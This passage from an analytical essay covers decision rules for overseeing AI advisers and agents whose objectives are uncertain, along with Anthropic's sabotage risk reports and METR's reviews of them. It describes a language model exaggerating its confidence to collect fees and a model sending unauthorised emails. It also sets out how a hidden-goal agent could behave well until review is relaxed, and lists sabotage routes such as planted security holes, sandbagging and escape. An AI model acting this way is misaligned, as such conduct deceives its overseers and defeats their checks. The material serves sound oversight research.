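The threshold is lowest when the user would be almost undecided without the advice. Suppose the hidden objective has a probability of 2%, the other two keep their usual ratio, and the auditor can recognise all three. Then *L* is about 18.0 and *G* is 22.1, so the company should follow the auditor if *a* is above 55%. If the hidden objective's probability is 5% instead, *G* rises to 50.5 and the threshold goes back up to 74%, because the company has a strong reason to choose sampled review whatever the auditor reports.

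### Taking every report at face value

An overseer using the best-estimate rule treats an adviser as truthful whenever that is more likely than not, so it takes every report at face value once *a* exceeds one half. In the two-option problem, the cautious user does the same above the threshold. But when *a* is between 50% and 85% in the auditor example, a company using the best-estimate rule would follow the auditor even though it could guarantee more by ignoring it.

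The doctor's two rules agree on every report only when the AI is certain to be truthful. At any lower value of *a*, they agree only on reports inside the trust region, which at 90% covers about half of a truthful AI's reports. In this example, capping the reports at 90% lowers the chance of a right decision from 83.3% to 82.4% if the AI is truthful, a hedging premium of less than one percentage point. If the AI is hostile, capping raises the chance from 25% to 55%. Taking every report at face value guarantees a better result than ignoring the AI only if *a* is above 86%.

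### When the user is wrong about *a*

The user needs a value for *a*, which clean tests may not supply. If the doctor uses the region for 90% but only 60% of such AIs are truthful, the guarantee is 71.5%, which is worse than ignoring the AI. That region does better than ignoring the AI as long as the true figure is above about 73%, so it tolerates a fairly large overestimate. A doctor who knows only that *a* is between 70% and 90% should use the region for 70%, because a rule never does worse with a truthful adviser than in its worst case.

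The doctor also has to know how informative a truthful AI would be. If the x-ray evidence were always conclusive, a truthful AI would report only 0% or 100%, and a doctor with *a* at 75% should treat a report of 100% as 75%. With the weaker evidence in the original example, the right figure is 64%. A hospital that replaced its AI with a more informative one would need a new cap even if it trusted both equally.

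### Advice over many decisions

The model covers a single decision, but most people consult an AI repeatedly and see how some of its advice turns out. Repeated use could encourage honesty, since an adviser that wants to be believed later has a reason to tell the truth now, as Joel Sobel showed in 1985. It could also let a hostile adviser earn trust on small matters before lying about a large one.

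In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study two rounds of advice from an AI whose honesty and ability are both unknown. In each round, the AI privately learns whether it would probably succeed at a task and reports high or low confidence. The user can pay it a fee to try, or do the task themselves, which costs more but is certain to succeed. A dishonest AI aims to collect the fee, which it gets even if it fails, rather than to harm the user.

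Full honesty cannot last in this game. If the user believed that every AI was honest, they would blame bad luck for a failure after a confident report. The AI could then exaggerate without damaging its reputation, so it would. In theory, a better reputation can also lead to more exaggeration when users hire only after a confident report. An AI whose reputation would survive a failure exaggerates on every hard task, while one that could lose the user's trust may do so only sometimes. A good record is therefore weak evidence that the next report is honest.

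The researchers then put a language model in the AI's place and told the model its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. A user who believed its reports lost 68% of the gains that an honest AI would have provided. About 71% of that loss came from information missing from the reports. Capping a report can stop it from doing damage but can't recover that information, so even a user who knew exactly how often the model exaggerated would have lost nearly half of the possible gains.

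In another test, the model had to estimate its own chances of answering real mathematics questions correctly. Outside the game, its average confidence was 82% and its accuracy was 73%, so it was not truthful in Dworczak and Smolin's sense even when it had nothing to gain. The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled in the game. When the model reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% of the time within it. This supports being wary of very confident reports, although the prospect of a fee, not hostility, made them less reliable in the game.

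Too much suspicion can also leave a user worse off. Arghal and colleagues calculated what would happen if every AI exaggerated in the way they had measured. A user who took reports at face value did worse than one with no AI unless at least 64% of the AIs were highly able. But once that share passed 73%, the trusting user did better than a sophisticated user who started with the wrong beliefs about honesty and ability, because the sophisticated user turned down too many capable AIs.

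### Whether to treat a misaligned adviser as hostile

The most questionable assumption is that a misaligned adviser does as much damage as it can. Dworczak and Smolin reply that they don't assume AI is actively adversarial. The user in their model cannot rule out any report that a misaligned AI might make, so they want a guarantee that holds for every such report.

That defence of the guarantee is fair, but a user who knows something about how AI systems fail may be able to do better. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's errors into *bias*, the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, and *variance*, which is inconsistency. Failures from variance resemble industrial accidents more than sabotage, and the paper argues that AI systems often misbehave in this way, without pursuing any consistent goal.

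Suppose a misaligned x-ray AI reports a random number between 0 and 100%. A doctor who knew this would move every report partway towards 50%, even moderate ones. With *a* at 75%, the doctor would treat a report of 99% as 87% and a report of 60% as 57.5%, and would be right 79.7% of the time. Taking reports at face value would give 79.2%, and the trust region would give 78.5%, so preparing for a hostile AI would lower accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. If a misaligned AI were instead hostile, a doctor who had prepared for random reports would be right only 72.7% of the time, 4 points less than with the trust region and worse than with no AI. A doctor who is unsure which failure to expect therefore has some reason to choose the trust region.

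The assumption matters more when *a* is low. When *a* is 40%, the cautious doctor ignores the AI and is right 75% of the time. If misaligned AIs only made random errors, a doctor who discounted the reports properly would be right 76.3% of the time. In the two-state case, advice from an AI that is probably misaligned is worthless only if its errors might be intended to mislead the user.

Knowing the adviser's objective can help even more. The language model in the confidence experiment overstated its chances of success but almost never understated them, reporting high confidence on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete. If it would probably complete half of all tasks, its high reports would be correct about 64% of the time and its low reports about 96% of the time. A user who knew that the model's objective was to earn fees could rely on its low reports and discount only the high ones,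 whereas a user guarding against every possible objective would have to doubt the low reports too.

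## What hedging costs in usefulness

Doubting an AI's reports, reviewing its work and restricting its access all lower the payoff if the AI has the objective the overseer expected. This loss is the hedging premium. In the coding example, it is 20 of a possible 100 points for sampled review and 80 for full review.

### Weighing the best case against the worst

An overseer who cannot put probabilities on objectives can still decide how much premium to pay by choosing a weight for the worst case. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed this in February 1951, for problems with too little evidence to support any probabilities. Under the *Hurwicz criterion*, the overseer chooses the policy with the highest value of

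η × (lowest payoff) + (1 − η) × (highest payoff)

The weight η measures caution. At η = 1 the overseer follows the worst-case rule, and at η = 0 it considers only the best case.

With all three objectives on the list, light checks score 100 − 1,100η, sampled review 80 − 130η and full review 20 − 10η. Sampled review scores highest for any weight η between about 2% and 50%, which is close to the 1.6% to 49% range of reserve weights from the break-even formula. Both methods put some weight on the lowest payoff, and they differ only in whether the rest goes to the highest payoff or to the average over the recognised objectives.

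The criterion ignores every payoff between the best and the worst. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains how this follows from conditions that look harmless. One is that only the payoffs matter, not which objective each belongs to. Another is that the overseer may merge two objectives if each policy being compared has the same payoff under both. Suppose one policy has payoffs of 100, 100 and −1,000 under three objectives, and another has 100, −1,000 and −1,000. The first condition lets the overseer reorder the second policy's payoffs as −1,000, −1,000 and 100. The first two objectives can then be merged, which leaves each policy with one payoff of 100 and one of −1,000, so the overseer must consider them equally good. Any policy with payoffs of 100, −1,000 and something in between must then be equally good too.

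Light checks would therefore get the same score whether their payoff with a score-seeking agent was 99 or −999. The criterion would give the company no reason to accept a free tool that raised this payoff from 20 to 60. Requiring the overseer to prefer every such free improvement would contradict the other conditions.

### A hospital that cannot tell friend from foe

Fudenberg and Liang apply the Hurwicz criterion to a hospital that lets an AI choose which patients receive a risky treatment. The payoff is 1 for treating a patient who benefits, −1 for treating one who does not, and 0 for leaving a patient untreated. The hospital knows what share of its patients would benefit, but not which ones. It can give the AI more information about them, such as scans or genetic markers, but it does not know how this information relates to whether a patient would benefit. The AI is either aligned with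 the hospital or hostile to it.

The hospital has two safeguards. It can fix the number of patients to treat and let the AI choose only which ones, much as Frankel's quotas do. It can also limit how informative the AI's inputs are, for example by withholding some data or making it coarser.

Each combination of safeguards has a best-case payoff, when the AI is aligned and the inputs are as useful as the limits allow, and a worst-case payoff, when the AI is hostile and conditions are equally favourable for doing harm. The *frontier* is the set of payoff pairs for which the hospital cannot raise one payoff without lowering the other.

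In Fudenberg and Liang's example, 4/9 of the patients would benefit, or 400 out of 900. Suppose the hospital puts no limit on the inputs and tells the AI to treat 400 people. An aligned AI could pick the 400 who would benefit, for a payoff of 400. A hostile AI could pick 400 of the other 500, for a payoff of −400. If the hospital weights the worst case at 5/8, the score is 3/8 × 400 − 5/8 × 400 = −100, or −1/9 per patient. Ignoring the AI and treating nobody would score 0.

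Limiting the number of treatments shrinks the possible gains and losses but does not improve the tradeoff between them. With unrestricted inputs, each patient the AI selects could add 1 to the best case or subtract 1 from the worst case. Fudenberg and Liang prove that every gain in the best case then comes with an equal loss in the worst case, whatever share of patients would benefit. The frontier is a straight line, so the hospital should rely fully on the AI if η is below one half and ignore it if η is above one half.

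### Why one-sided limits help

The hospital can do better by limiting the AI's inputs. Suppose it chooses information that sorts patients into categories, and it knows that at least one-third of each category would benefit from treatment. The most useful sorting of this kind would put 150 patients, all of whom benefit, in one category and the other 750, of whom 250 benefit, in another. The hospital tells the AI to treat 150 patients, or one-sixth of the total.

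An aligned AI picks the first category, for a payoff of 150. A hostile AI picks 150 people from the second, of whom 50 benefit and 100 do not, for a payoff of −50. With a weight of 5/8 on the worst case, the score is 3/8 × 150 − 5/8 × 50 = 25, or 1/36 per patient. Fudenberg and Liang show that no other design scores higher at this weight. The limits reduce the greatest possible loss from 400 to 50, but the hedging premium is high because they also lower the best possible payoff from an aligned AI from 400 to 150.

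These limits are one-sided, since the input is allowed to identify people who are certain to benefit but not people who are certain to be harmed. To see the effect, suppose the hospital also required that at most two-thirds of any category benefit. The most useful sorting would then have one category of 300 people and another of 600, with 200 people benefiting in each. If the AI treats the 300, the payoff is 100 in the best case and −100 in the worst, so the possible gain again equals the possible loss. Removing the upper limit raises the best case to 150 and the worst case to −50, because the hospital can get a larger benefit from treating half as many people.

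Raising the lower limit involves a real sacrifice, because it protects patients from a hostile AI but makes it harder for an aligned AI to find the people who benefit. If a share *p* of patients benefits and *p* is below one half, the best lower limit is

1 − √((1 − *p*) / (2η))

for weights between (1 − *p*)/2 and 1/(2(1 − *p*)). Below that range the hospital should not limit the inputs at all, and above it the hospital should ignore the AI. For the 900 patients in the example, this gives the following designs.

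| Weight on the worst case | Smallest share that may benefit in any category | Patients treated | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | No limit | 400 | 400 | −400 |
| 50% | 25% | 229 | 229 | −112 |
| 62.5% | 33% | 150 | 150 | −50 |
| 80% | 41% | 51 | 51 | −9 |
| 90% or more | AI not used | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without limits on its inputs, the AI is useful only to a hospital that puts less than half the weight on the worst case. With the right limits, it can be slightly useful even to a hospital that puts 80% of the weight there.

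If most patients would benefit, the default is to treat everyone, and the AI's job is to find those who should not be treated. The limits are then reversed, so the input may identify people who are certain to be harmed but not people who are certain to benefit.

### Where to stop relying on the AI first

As a hospital becomes more cautious, it should first stop using the AI for the patients whose default treatment is clearest. Fudenberg and Liang give an example with three age groups.

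| Age group | Share who benefit | Default | Weight at which the hospital stops using the AI |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| 18–39 | 4/9 | Treat nobody | 90% |
| 40–75 | 7/10 | Treat everyone | 71% |
| Over 75 | 1/10 | Treat nobody | 56% |

The last column follows from what the hospital can gain or lose by letting the AI override the default for one person. The gain is at most 1, for treating someone who benefits or sparing someone who would be harmed. Even under very tight limits, a hostile AI can override the default for a typical member of the group, which loses 0.8 on average in the oldest group, where treatment helps one person in ten and fails the other nine, but only 0.11 in the youngest. Limits on the inputs cannot reduce this loss further, because the categories must average out to the group's overall rate. Using the AI is worthwhile when (1 − η) × 1 exceeds η times this loss, so the cutoff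 for η is 1/1.8, or 56%, for the oldest group and 1/1.11, or 90%, for the youngest.

A software company could apply the same reasoning by giving an agent more say over changes that engineers find hard to judge than over changes they would almost always accept or reject. But it would need to allow for unequal stakes. If a bad change did nine times as much harm as a good one did good, accepting and rejecting would be equally attractive when 90% of changes were good, not 50%.

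Without a fixed number of treatments, a hostile AI in the first example could also treat all 500 people who would not benefit, instead of 400. In an earlier version of the model, from September 2025, Fudenberg and Liang had the AI report success rates, and the designer treated every category with a reported rate of at least one half. Suppose one category contains exactly the 40% of patients who would benefit. A hostile AI could report a success rate of zero for that category and two-thirds for the other 60% of patients. The report matches the known overall rate of 40%, so the hospital can't detect the lie, and it treats only the 60% who would not benefit.

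This design would be harder to put into practice. The hospital has to know that no category falls below the limit, even though it does not know what the categories predict. Fudenberg and Liang assume that suitable inputs exist and leave deriving the limits from real data to later work. They also treat the AI as either completely aligned or completely hostile, and suggest studying partial alignment next. The model does not specify how much weight the hospital should put on the worst case.

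### Setting caution from experience

An overseer who does not want to fix a weight in advance can instead choose an acceptable rate of harm and adjust the level of caution as results come in. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, give a rule for doing this without any probabilities. Let λ be the level of caution, ℓ the harm observed at each step, on a scale from 0 to 1, and α the acceptable average. After each step, the overseer sets

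λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + *k*(ℓₜ − α)

where *k* is the size of the adjustments. (In the original paper a higher λ means less caution, so the signs are reversed.) If α is 5%, a step with the maximum harm raises λ by 0.95*k* and a harmless step lowers it by 0.05*k*. Nineteen harmless steps therefore cancel one harmful one, and caution stays level only if one step in 20 does harm.

The guarantee comes from adding up the adjustments.

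1. Over *T* steps, λ rises by *k* × (total harm − α*T*).
2. Rearranging this, the average harm is α plus the rise in λ divided by *kT*.
3. Suppose that harm stops as soon as λ reaches some safe level. From there λ can only fall, so it never goes more than one adjustment above the safe level.

The average harm is therefore at most

α + [(λ_safe − λ₁)/*k* + 1] / *T*

If λ starts at 0, the safe level is 1 and *k* is 0.1, the second term is 11/*T*. The average harm could still be 11 percentage points above the target after 100 steps, but only 1.1 points above it after 1,000. Lekeufack and colleagues also cover cases where harm takes several steps to stop, such as when a robot needs time to turn.

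The guarantee makes no assumptions about the agent's objective, and it holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces. But it requires a safe setting. It also covers only harm, so the overseer might meet the target with a system that gets very little done.

In one of Lekeufack and colleagues' simulations, a robot had to cross an area busy with pedestrians whose movements came from real recordings. A robot that ignored people arrived in 8.6 seconds but collided with someone. A robot with its caution fixed at a high level never arrived. With the adjustable rule, the robot arrived without a collision at the three larger step sizes, but it took 16 to 17 seconds, about twice as long as the robot that ignored people. At the smallest step size, it adapted too slowly and collided with someone.

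Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, used the same rule to set how much influence a panel of weaker AI overseers has over a stronger agent. The agent scores each available action for usefulness, and the overseers score it too. The system then selects the action with the highest value of

usefulness − λ × (total difference between the overseers' scores for this action and for a safe default)

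At λ = 0 the overseers have no influence. When λ is high enough, the system always selects the safe default.

The test used two text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark in which a player can often get ahead by lying, stealing or killing. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The five overseers were copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, each looking for a different kind of wrongdoing. The loss counted only violations beyond those in the least harmful option available. The figures are averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

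| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No influence from overseers | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |
| 15% target | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| 10% target | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| 5% target | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Always the safe default | 0.0% | 35.0 | 0.0% | 250.0 |

Violation rates were close to the target or below it. The rate slightly exceeded the 5% target but stayed well within the guarantee, which is loose after only 100 steps.

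The reward lost is a rough measure of the hedging premium, and it differed greatly between the games. At the 15% target, the agent lost nothing measurable in the first game, perhaps because decent conduct often paid off there, but it lost 21% of its reward in the second. At the 10% target, the losses were 9% and 24%. In *Pendragon Rising*, going from the 5% target to no violations reduced reward by about 11 points for each percentage point, roughly twice as much as the earlier reductions did. An overseer therefore can't assume that caution will sacrifice little reward in one task because it sacrificed little in another.

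In these games, another copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had labelled the options, so the system received feedback after every step on whether the agent had committed a violation. Overman and Bayati note that in many real settings such labels arrive rarely or come from a judge that makes mistakes. They prove that the guarantee still holds when labels arrive after a limited delay, and that random errors in the labels add only a term that shrinks over time; errors that all go in one direction are more serious.

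### When nobody sees the harm

If the company fails to notice a harmful action, it records the step as harmless and lowers its caution. If it notices only one harmful action in four, the rule would hold the rate of noticed harm at 5%, so the true rate could settle at around 20%.

An agent with the hidden objective could exploit this rule completely. With *k* at 0.1 and α at 5%, each clean step lowers λ by 0.005, so 200 clean steps would take it from 1 to 0. If a high λ means full review and a low λ means light checks, the agent only has to behave well for that long before the company stops looking closely. The rule works much better against a score-seeking agent whose shoddy work soon shows up as faults.

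Random checks can reveal some of the harm that the company would otherwise miss. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI whose decisions each come with a confidence score. An expert audits every decision that scores below a threshold and a random share γ of the rest. If γ is 2%, each error found in these random checks represents about 50 errors, most of which nobody saw, so the method gives it 50 times the weight when adjusting the threshold. On average, unseen errors then no longer count as successes.

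The aim is to keep the share of the AI's errors that escape an audit close to a target. Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected number of unaudited errors, divided by the expected number of all errors, differs from the target by at most

(1/*k* + 1/γ) / *n*

where *n* is the expected number of errors. This holds even if the AI adapts to earlier audits, as long as it cannot predict which decisions the expert will check next.

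The bound depends on the number of errors, not the number of decisions. With 2% spot checks and a step size of 0.01, the numerator is 150. After 10,000 errors, the share that escapes is within 1.5 percentage points of the target. After 1,000 errors the margin is 15 points, and with a target of 5% the bound says nothing useful until there have been about 160. A company worried about a single backdoor gets no protection from it, however many harmless changes the agent makes. (Gibbs and colleagues discuss a different measure of error that gives better bounds when errors are rare.)

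The method also assumes that an audit always finds any error present. If engineers miss a backdoor in a change, they will record the change as correct, and weighting their findings differently cannot reveal the backdoor.

### When nobody can undo the harm

Even if the company sees all the harm, a limit on the average allows some disasters. Suppose the company scales its losses so that the disaster under light checks counts as 1. A target of 5% then permits one disaster in every 20 steps. The company could lower the target to one in 10,000, but with the starting values above, the second term of the guarantee would take 110,000 steps to fall to that level. The rule also raises caution only after the harm has happened. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

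A very low average risk per step can also add up to a high total risk. If each step has a one in 100,000 chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance of getting through a million steps without one is about one in 22,000.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study this problem by multiplying the chances of avoiding disaster at each step instead of averaging the losses. Their agent can ask a mentor what to do but gets no other feedback about how risky its actions are. They prove that, in general, an agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor would always avoid one.

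1. Divide the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, and learning which is safe in one section reveals nothing about the rest.
2. If there are far more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them, and a constant share of its guesses will be wrong.
3. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk. But the number of steps grows faster than the number of sections, so the small risks accumulate until disaster is nearly certain.

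This is a worst case, and Plaut and colleagues also show when an agent can do better. The mentor's way of deciding has to be simple enough to learn from examples, and an action the mentor considers safe in one situation has to be nearly as safe in similar ones. The agent can then mostly follow what it has learned, and ask for help when a situation is too different from any in which the mentor chose the action it would take. Over time, its total extra risk over the mentor's falls towards zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks for help.

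That share may fall very slowly, which also makes the AI less useful. Under Plaut and colleagues' bound, ignoring logarithms, halving the rate of questions takes about 64 times as many steps if one number is enough to describe each situation, and more than four trillion times as many if it takes ten. A real system might do much better than the bound, but an overseer could not count on it.

The procedure also works only if the agent follows it. An agent with the hidden objective has no reason to ask for help before doing something harmful, so the overseer would have to decide from outside which situations were unfamiliar and stop the agent in each one until someone had reviewed it.

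## How AI developers handle uncertainty about their models' objectives

AI developers rarely name a decision rule, but Anthropic has published enough of its reasoning to compare it with the rules above. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025, was the first in a series. It rated the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as very low, but not fully negligible. By August 2026, after several more capable models, the company had raised its rating to "low".

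### The case for Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic made a detailed argument about its model Claude Opus 4.6 in a *Sabotage Risk Report*, and included a nearly identical version in its broader *Risk Report* (2026). *Sabotage* here means an AI using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model that writes much of a company's code could leave a security hole for a later model to use.

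Anthropic distinguishes two ways a model could have a dangerous objective. A model with *coherent* misaligned goals would pursue them across many situations and try to hide them. A model with *context-dependent* misalignment would take on a dangerous goal only in a narrow set of situations, and would neither pursue nor hide it elsewhere.

1. Anthropic's training is unlikely to produce coherent misaligned goals. Similar earlier models had shown no warning signs in wide use. Another AI scored the training tasks from 0 to 100 for how far they might reward seeking power, and gave none a score above 18. When researchers set out to create misaligned models, small changes to normal training did not readily produce consistent or well-hidden goals.
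2. An alignment assessment found no such goals. Researchers put the model in simulated scenarios, studied its internal workings and monitored early use. They found that it was sometimes too eager, and in rare cases sent unauthorised emails to complete a task. Anthropic thinks the simple goal of finishing assigned work explains these lapses.
3. The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. It made careless mistakes, such as deleting files by accident, which suggests that it could not keep a secret across a large number of tests. When researchers told it to complete a suspicious side task while appearing to do only its main task, it succeeded 18% of the time.
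4. The model is too weak at unspoken reasoning and at long, complex plans to get an ambitious harmful action past the company's safeguards.

The first three claims correspond to the parts of Bayes' rule: the probability before testing that the model has coherent misaligned goals, the test result, and the chance of that result if the model had such goals. Anthropic does not put numbers on them. As with the audits of planted behaviours, a clean result is weak evidence if a model with such goals would often pass, so the argument depends heavily on the third claim.

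Anthropic's next step resembles the best-estimate rule. Anthropic concludes that the evidence rules out dangerous coherent goals "with high but not perfect confidence", and assumes in the rest of the analysis that the model has none. It doesn't make the same assumption about context-dependent misalignment, because it allows that rare, undiscovered forms may exist and that some could arise in settings where sabotage is possible. This works like a reserve weight, although Anthropic never states its size.

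Anthropic's final judgement is closer to the averaging rule. The company rates the overall risk as very low but not negligible, and argues that its work passes a cost-benefit test for society because staying at the frontier lets it do other useful things. Nothing in the argument resembles the worst-case rule, which ignores probabilities.

### Steps that would hold whatever the model's goals

Anthropic considers eight ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe, and rates how much each of several factors reduces the risk. One factor is the model's apparent lack of any tendency to attempt sabotage, which depends on the estimate of its goals. Another is monitoring and related safeguards, which could stop a model whatever its goals.

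| Route to catastrophe | Lack of tendency to try | Monitoring and related safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotaging a few important pieces of safety research | Moderate | Moderate |
| Leaving security holes for later models | Moderate | Moderate |
| Corrupting later models' training data | Strong | Moderate |
| Escaping and operating independently | Moderate | Moderate |
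| Running inside the company without permission | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Moderate | Moderate |
| Sabotaging decisions in major governments | Strong | Weak |

Anthropic never rates its safeguards as "strong", and never rates them above the model's lack of a tendency to try to cause harm. Its case for low risk therefore depends more on its estimate of the model's goals than on protections that would work if that estimate were wrong. Anthropic also lists other factors for some routes to harm, such as ordinary defences against security holes. It says that a substantial change in its findings on goals, abilities or safeguards could raise the risk substantially.

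The safeguards include human review of code, automated monitoring of some of the model's work, and limits on access to sensitive systems. An engineer who finds a security hole can remove it without knowing why the model put it there. Anthropic also argues that it needs to catch only a few clear attempts, because it would then restrict or modify the model. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of being caught, a model that made 30 attempts would have about a 4% chance of escaping notice, compared with 90% for a model that needed only one.

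This reasoning fails for deliberately poor research. A model would have to do it very often, but each instance can look like an ordinary mistake. Here Anthropic relies partly on a limit to the damage. Because people took part in every critical stage of its safety research, it thought deliberate underperformance would be unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard. That limit doesn't depend on the model's goals, but Anthropic expected it to weaken as AI took over more of the research.

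The fourth claim, about the model's abilities, is less independent of its goals than it seems, because a model with a hidden goal might do badly on purpose when researchers test it. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely in mathematics and programming, where training rewarded the model for doing well. Deliberate underperformance is harder to rule out in tests of sabotage ability, and for those Anthropic relies on its first claim, that training is unlikely to produce such goals. So some of the evidence that the safeguards are adequate depends on the estimate they are meant to back up.

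### Where METR found the evidence thin

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, read the unredacted sabotage report and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was very low but not negligible. It also agrees with three of the four claims, but rates the remaining claim, that the model could not hide misaligned goals from the assessment, "uncertain".

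METR worried mainly that the model could recognise artificial tests and behave differently in them. Anthropic had tried to make its scenarios more realistic and to suppress the model's awareness of being tested, but METR wanted a deeper analysis of how that awareness affected behaviour. METR also pointed to mild misbehaviour that the alignment assessment had missed, which suggests that the assessment might have missed other things, perhaps including worse ones.

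A smaller criticism from METR is that Anthropic never specified what kind or frequency of misbehaviour would have counted as evidence of dangerous coherent goals. Without such a standard, it is hard to say how likely a model with those goals would have been to fail, and so how much a pass should lower the probability that the model has them.

METR also found the evidence on the model's abilities limited. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR doubted that a small staff survey would reliably reveal a dangerous new ability. METR also thought the model might do better at secret side tasks with extra training, although Anthropic had told METR privately that flaws in the experiment had probably inflated the reported score.

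METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. This record is useful evidence against goals that would become apparent early, but much weaker evidence about whether a model is waiting for a better opportunity. Anthropic accepts that such a model is possible in principle, but considers it very unlikely at this level of ability without earlier failures that gave warning.

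METR did not agree with all of the February report. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), it concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low.

### The August 2026 risk model

The February argument rested partly on Anthropic's experience with earlier models. In its April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company gave that experience less weight because the model under review, Claude Mythos Preview, was so much more capable than Opus 4.6. Anthropic also assessed the risk in two steps, first considering whether the model would attempt something harmful and then whether the attempt would succeed.

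Anthropic turned this into a more formal model in its August 2026 risk report, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and criticises in *Anthropic Risk Report*. For harm through the eight routes by misalignment that nobody created on purpose, the model is

risk = sum over three kinds of misalignment of (chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm not prevented)

Misalignment is *known* if the company has reason to think it probably exists. Unknown misalignment is *pervasive* if it occurs across a broad range of situations and should have shown up in training or testing, and *context-dependent* if it is narrow enough for the company to have missed it. Unknown misalignment counts in the model only if it is severe enough to contribute to one of the eight routes.

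| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm before safeguards | Would safeguards prevent catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No separate rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Included in expected harm | Low | Likely |

Two of the three terms cover misalignment that nobody has identified, so unrecognised objectives get some weight. This model uses expected harm, whereas the contamination formula assigns the reserve weight to each policy's worst outcome. The model is in effect the averaging rule with catch-all entries on the list. Anthropic separately considers harm by a route other than the eight and misalignment that a person or an AI has engineered deliberately, and judges both to be low-risk.

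The ratings are verbal, but invented numbers can illustrate which ones matter most. Suppose known misalignment certainly exists and would do 10 units of harm, of which safeguards prevent 90%, leaving 1 unit. Suppose unknown pervasive misalignment has a 1% chance of existing and would do 1,000 units of harm, of which safeguards prevent half, leaving 5 expected units. In this example, the least likely kind of misalignment contributes the most risk, so the conclusion depends heavily on how unlikely it is.

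The factors can also be wrong for the same reason. Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models are poor at concealing misaligned reasoning and actions, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. If the models were better at concealment than Anthropic believes, pervasive misalignment would be more likely to have escaped notice, and safeguards would be less likely to stop it. If the chance were 5% instead of 1% and safeguards prevented nothing, the 5 units would become 50. Mowshowitz makes a similar objection to the "somewhat likely" rating in the table, arguing that a company that had failed to detect pervasive misalignment would probably also have failed to guard against it.

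Mowshowitz also doubts that the eight routes represent the ones nobody has thought of. Anthropic knew about these eight while designing its defences, so its success against them may not carry over to routes it didn't anticipate. Machine learning researchers avoid the same mistake by testing a system on examples kept out of its training.

Anthropic said that its argument probably still supported a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because of increased uncertainty. This choice hedges modestly against errors in the risk model itself, in the spirit of the distributionally robust rule. SiliconANGLE reported that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. According to Mowshowitz, models in one evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times and attacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review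 prompted by events at OpenAI. Because it missed those attacks, Anthropic has less reason to assume that it would notice misalignment elsewhere.

### Other developers

Google DeepMind's strategy for advanced AI, which *Risk Areas* summarises, similarly has two lines of defence against misalignment. The first aims to give the model the right objective through measures applied to the model itself, such as using AI to help people supervise it. The second aims to limit the harm if the objective is wrong, through measures applied to the system around the model, such as monitoring and access controls. The strategy alone does not determine how much usefulness to give up for the second line.

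Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta took part in an outside assessment of the AI agents they use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk of a rogue deployment, in which agents operate without the company's permission or control. Having one assessor apply the same approach to all four companies makes it harder for any of them to get a reassuring result by choosing which dangers to consider, though all four could still overlook the same danger.

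### Delaying the next model

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the Associated Press story *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

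The six-week delay reduces the company's lead. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, and between about an eighth and a quarter of a lead of six to twelve months. Anthropic had told investors in October that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue.

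Outsiders cannot easily check how much Anthropic gave up. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, points out that the company's own documents are the only evidence of when training would have begun, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Investors did not seem to mind the delay, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. However, index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay.

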